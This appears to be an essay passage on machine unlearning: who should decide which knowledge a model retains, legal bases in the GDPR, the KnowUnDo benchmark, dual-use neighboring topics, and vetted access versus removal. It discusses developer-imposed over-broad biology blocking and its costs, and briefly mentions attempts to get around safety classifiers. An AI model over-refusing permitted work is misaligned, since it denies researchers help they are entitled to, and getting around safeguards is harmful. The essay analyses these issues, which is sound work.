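Choosing what to protect involves value judgments, which is a reason not to leave it to whoever trains the model as a technical matter. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues against separating the obviously ethical or political aspects of a benchmark from its technical features. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues that even accuracy becomes politically loaded once researchers prioritize it and choose how to measure it. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) annotated 100 highly cited papers and found that 15% connected their project to a need in society and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

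These works concern machine learning in general. They are good evidence that researchers make value judgments without stating them, but they don't show that anyone else would judge better. Unlearning researchers rarely argue that a particular person or group should choose what is protected, so we have to infer support for most of the candidates from what people do.

In practice, the developer usually chooses. Developers have the model and the means to test it, they can correct mistakes quickly, and they are often legally responsible for the result. The main objection is that they don't bear most of the losses and have reasons of their own for accepting them. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the priority was to release the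 model safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". That may have been the right decision, but biologists bore much of the loss.

Experts in the hazardous field can tell which facts an attacker would be missing, and Li and colleagues relied on such experts to write WMDP's questions. But experts asked to identify dangerous facts have little reason to notice their other uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A toxicologist asked only about weapons might well list that work for removal.

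Experts in neighboring fields are worth consulting because they know which questions their colleagues and students ask, and which wrong answers would do harm. However, they may not recognize a hazard, and they have an interest in keeping everything. It is also hard to know which fields to include, since Ko and colleagues found damage on topics as distant as folklore and food. The closest example in practice is Anthropic, which consulted internal and external experts when it revised its biology safeguards but doesn't name their fields.

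The affected users have the best claim in principle, because they bear the losses. Article 35(9) of the GDPR (EUR-Lex, 2016) gives some support for consulting people before a decision. It requires a company assessing high-risk processing to seek the views of "data subjects or their representatives" where appropriate. Data subjects are the people the data describe, so the requirement covers someone who wants their records removed but not someone who would have asked the model a question.

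Consulting users is hard because nobody knows before the removal exactly who will lose. A simple majority vote could also have the same weaknesses as the average, since 90% of the users in the example do better under X. In practice, users tend to object afterwards. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

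Automatic selection of retain data can find neighbors of the forget set that no committee would list, and it could keep up with thousands of deletion requests. *What Should LLMs Forget* supports using automatic selection for training, and Su and colleagues support the related idea of screening forget sets by predicted damage. The objection is that an algorithm can estimate which knowledge is at risk but not which knowledge is worth keeping. A fact about a minor celebrity and a fact about drug interactions may be equally close to the forget set. Someone also has to choose the pool of examples that the algorithm searches.

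### What erasure law protects

Lawmakers can weigh one person's interests against another's with an authority that no developer has, and they can bind every company at once. Article 17(3) of the GDPR is an existing example. It withdraws the right to erasure where processing the data is necessary for:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation, a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
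- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would probably make their aims impossible or seriously impair them
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

These exceptions rank some interests above a person's wish for deletion. Developers make the same kind of judgment, without stating it, when they choose a retain set. But a legal commentary on Mondaq calls the exception for free expression vague and explains that each member state has to balance these interests through its own law. A developer serving all of Europe might therefore need to keep a fact for users in one country and remove it for users in another.

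The exceptions also determine only whether a company must delete the requested data, not what else it may damage in doing so. Under Articles 15 and 20, a person's right to get a copy of their data, or to move it to another company, must not adversely affect "the rights and freedoms of others". Article 17, which covers erasure, has no such clause. The business partner whose success appears only in the deleted report would have to rely on an exception written for other conflicts. Lawmakers could close this gap, because Article 23 lets them restrict the right to erasure to protect other people.

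### A retain set drawn from the law

*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses law to choose what a model should keep. Its benchmark, KnowUnDo, divides knowledge about the same book or person into an "unlearn scope" and a "retention scope".

For 30 real books, Tian and colleagues start from American copyright law. An author has the exclusive right to prepare derivative works, so requests to revise or extend a book go into the unlearn scope. Reviews, recommendations and basic facts about the book go into the retention scope because they are probably fair use. Books whose copyright has expired also go into the retention scope. For 60 instances about invented authors, the team cites the GDPR and California's privacy law. The model should keep an author's name, genre, birth details and awards, and forget their parents, email and address. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the team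 checked the data by hand.

The table shows results for the invented authors with Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent.

| Method | Unlearn scope forgotten | Retention scope kept | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 100 | 45.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.6 | 2.5 | 33.1 |
| With KL retain loss on unrelated data | 94.2 | 4.3 | 44.8 |
| With ordinary retain loss on the retention scope | 90.4 | 66.0 | 44.0 |
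| MemFlex | 83.0 | 81.8 | 44.4 |

With unrelated retain data, MMLU accuracy fell by only half a point, but the model lost nearly everything it was supposed to keep about the authors. Training on the retention scope saved two thirds of that knowledge. MemFlex, Tian and colleagues' own method, saved more by updating only the parts of the model where the gradients of the two scopes point in sufficiently different directions, though it also forgot less of what it was meant to forget. The protection that the ordinary retain loss provided was fragile. When Tian and colleagues put a stock opening line, "You are a helpful assistant", before the questions, performance dropped sharply and the model gave nonsensical answers.

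KnowUnDo makes its choices visible, which is an advance. But the laws don't contain the lists that Tian and colleagues derive from them. American courts decide fair use case by case, and a parody that revises a book might count as fair use. Neither privacy law has a rule that a model should keep an author's awards but forget their parents' names. If a novelist writes about a famous father, many readers would object to removing his name. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only a few laws and that their scopes don't cover every category.

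Law is therefore better suited to setting a minimum than to writing the whole retain set. The other candidates also do better with part of the job. Experts in the hazardous field can propose what to remove, experts in neighboring fields and users can say what they need, and an algorithm can search for damage that none of them would expect. In most cases the developer then has to make the final choice, but others can hold the developer to that choice if it is published.

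### Neighbors that also help attackers

A safety researcher could object that some nearby knowledge should be removed too. An attacker who knows the harmless part of a subject may be able to work out the rest, and the same work can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. On this view, a low score on boundary questions is sometimes a sign that the removal worked.

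The objection is sound for some topics. Li and colleagues openly made such a choice when they decided to remove knowledge of viral vectors. Anthropic describes the same dilemma with adeno-associated viruses, which are used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic's models can predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

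Losing knowledge related to a hazard isn't necessarily desirable. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system that must not help with bombs should block only step-by-step weapon instructions or "also broadly relevant chemistry knowledge". They answer that this depends on the application and that the trade-offs should be explicit. A developer could make them explicit by giving each topic one of four labels. The examples here are illustrative.

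| Label | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Protocols for enhancing a virus | The model should fail |
| Give up | Design of viral vectors | Record the loss, and check that it hinders attackers |
| Protect | How vaccines work | The loss should stay below a stated cap |
| Not considered | Veterinary virology | Report the effect as unknown |

A developer can test whether giving up a neighboring topic makes a model safer. The developer can make two versions of the model, one that has lost only the hazardous knowledge and one that has also lost the neighboring topic, and ask expert testers to attempt the same safe stand-in for a dangerous task with each. If both versions help equally little, giving up the topic gained nothing. Current methods may be too imprecise to remove only the hazardous knowledge, but then the loss of the neighboring topic is a limit of the method, not a safety measure.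 Small studies could also miss a rare attacker who would succeed only with the extra knowledge, so a developer may reasonably give up a topic on weaker evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic.

### Stating the choice and checking it

A written statement with labels like these would take little effort and would prevent a developer from deciding after the fact that whatever the model lost was expendable. Anthropic's August 2026 post comes close to this for a system that blocks questions. Anthropic lists interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology among the uses it wants to allow, and virology, toxicology and molecular design among those it still blocks. It also admits to a "safety margin" of very probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. Readers can dispute the entries in such a list, whereas an MMLU average gives them nothing comparable to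 dispute. However, a list can only include losses that people have thought of.

Repairing known failures proves little by itself, as Ko and colleagues' attempts showed. Tests held out from training would show whether the protection extends beyond the examples used. The developer could divide the questions for each protected topic into one part for training, one for choosing settings and one that nobody opens until the end. An outside body could keep the last part. At least some held-out questions should be written by people who didn't write the training questions, so that they don't share a template with them.

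Reporting results for each group requires more test questions. Measuring an accuracy near 50% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 questions. Ten groups would need almost 4,000, roughly the size of the whole WMDP benchmark, and each group would need questions in its own language and style. Comparing both models on the same questions reduces the number somewhat. A developer who can test only a few groups should choose them before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to report only those that did well.

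Predicting damage beforehand, as Su and colleagues propose, can help a developer decide which tests to write. The developer could document the knowledge that users might lose in the format of Article 35 of the GDPR, which concerns risks to the people whom the data describe. Before high-risk processing, the article requires a company to describe what it plans, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The company must also review the assessment, where necessary, when the risk changes.

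The written statement and the sealed tests seem the most worthwhile, because they take little effort and make every other number easier to interpret. All four steps depend on the developer publishing unfavorable results, which a company may be reluctant to do without pressure from customers, journals or regulators.

### Restricting access instead of removing knowledge

Much of the conflict arises because removing knowledge from a model denies it to the virologist as well as the attacker. A company that runs a model on its own servers can instead leave the knowledge in place and control who has access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. The public uses Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. Vetted organizations can apply for Mythos through verification programs for life sciences and cybersecurity.

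OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT‑Rosalind, a specialized model for biology and drug discovery presented in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Eligible organizations worldwide have been able to use it since September 2026. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments.

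Restricting access has two large advantages over removing knowledge. Specialists keep the knowledge, and the company can correct an overly broad boundary without retraining the main model. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for the classifier that screens requests and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Blocked users also get a notice and an answer from a weaker but capable model, which is much better than the gibberish some unlearned models produce.

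Because the published figures are averages, they still don't show who loses. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but for a biologist who used the model only for biology, the share must have been close to 100%. The later 85% reduction presumably did little for virologists, whose subject remained on the blocked list.

Vetting also disadvantages people who have a legitimate need but no way to prove it. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application for using its general models with fewer restrictions, is open only to organizations with a verifiable identity, channels for reporting misconduct, and a named person responsible for insider threats. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion. A university or drug company can meet these conditions far more easily than an independent researcher or a small clinic. Anthropic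 makes some allowance for small groups, and its grant program for rare-disease research mentions possible exemptions from the biology classifiers, but applicants have to know to ask for one.

In the example with methods X and Y, suppose half the virologists obtain full access and the rest lose 50 points. The group's average loss falls to 25, but the worst-group loss is still 50 if the unvetted virologists count as a separate group.

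Access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to any user. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export control directive. Users also lose some privacy, since Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Because the knowledge is still in the model, anyone who steals the model or gets around the classifiers has access to all of that knowledge. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

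Developers can't vet the users of a model that anyone can download, because whoever runs it can leave out the classifier. They have to remove the knowledge, filter it out before training or accept the risk. For hosted models, restricted access seems better for dual-use knowledge that specialists need, while removal makes more sense for material that hardly anyone needs. The virology student falls between these two cases. OpenAI's approved uses include "institutionally supervised scientific education", so the student might get full access through a university, but not by applying alone.
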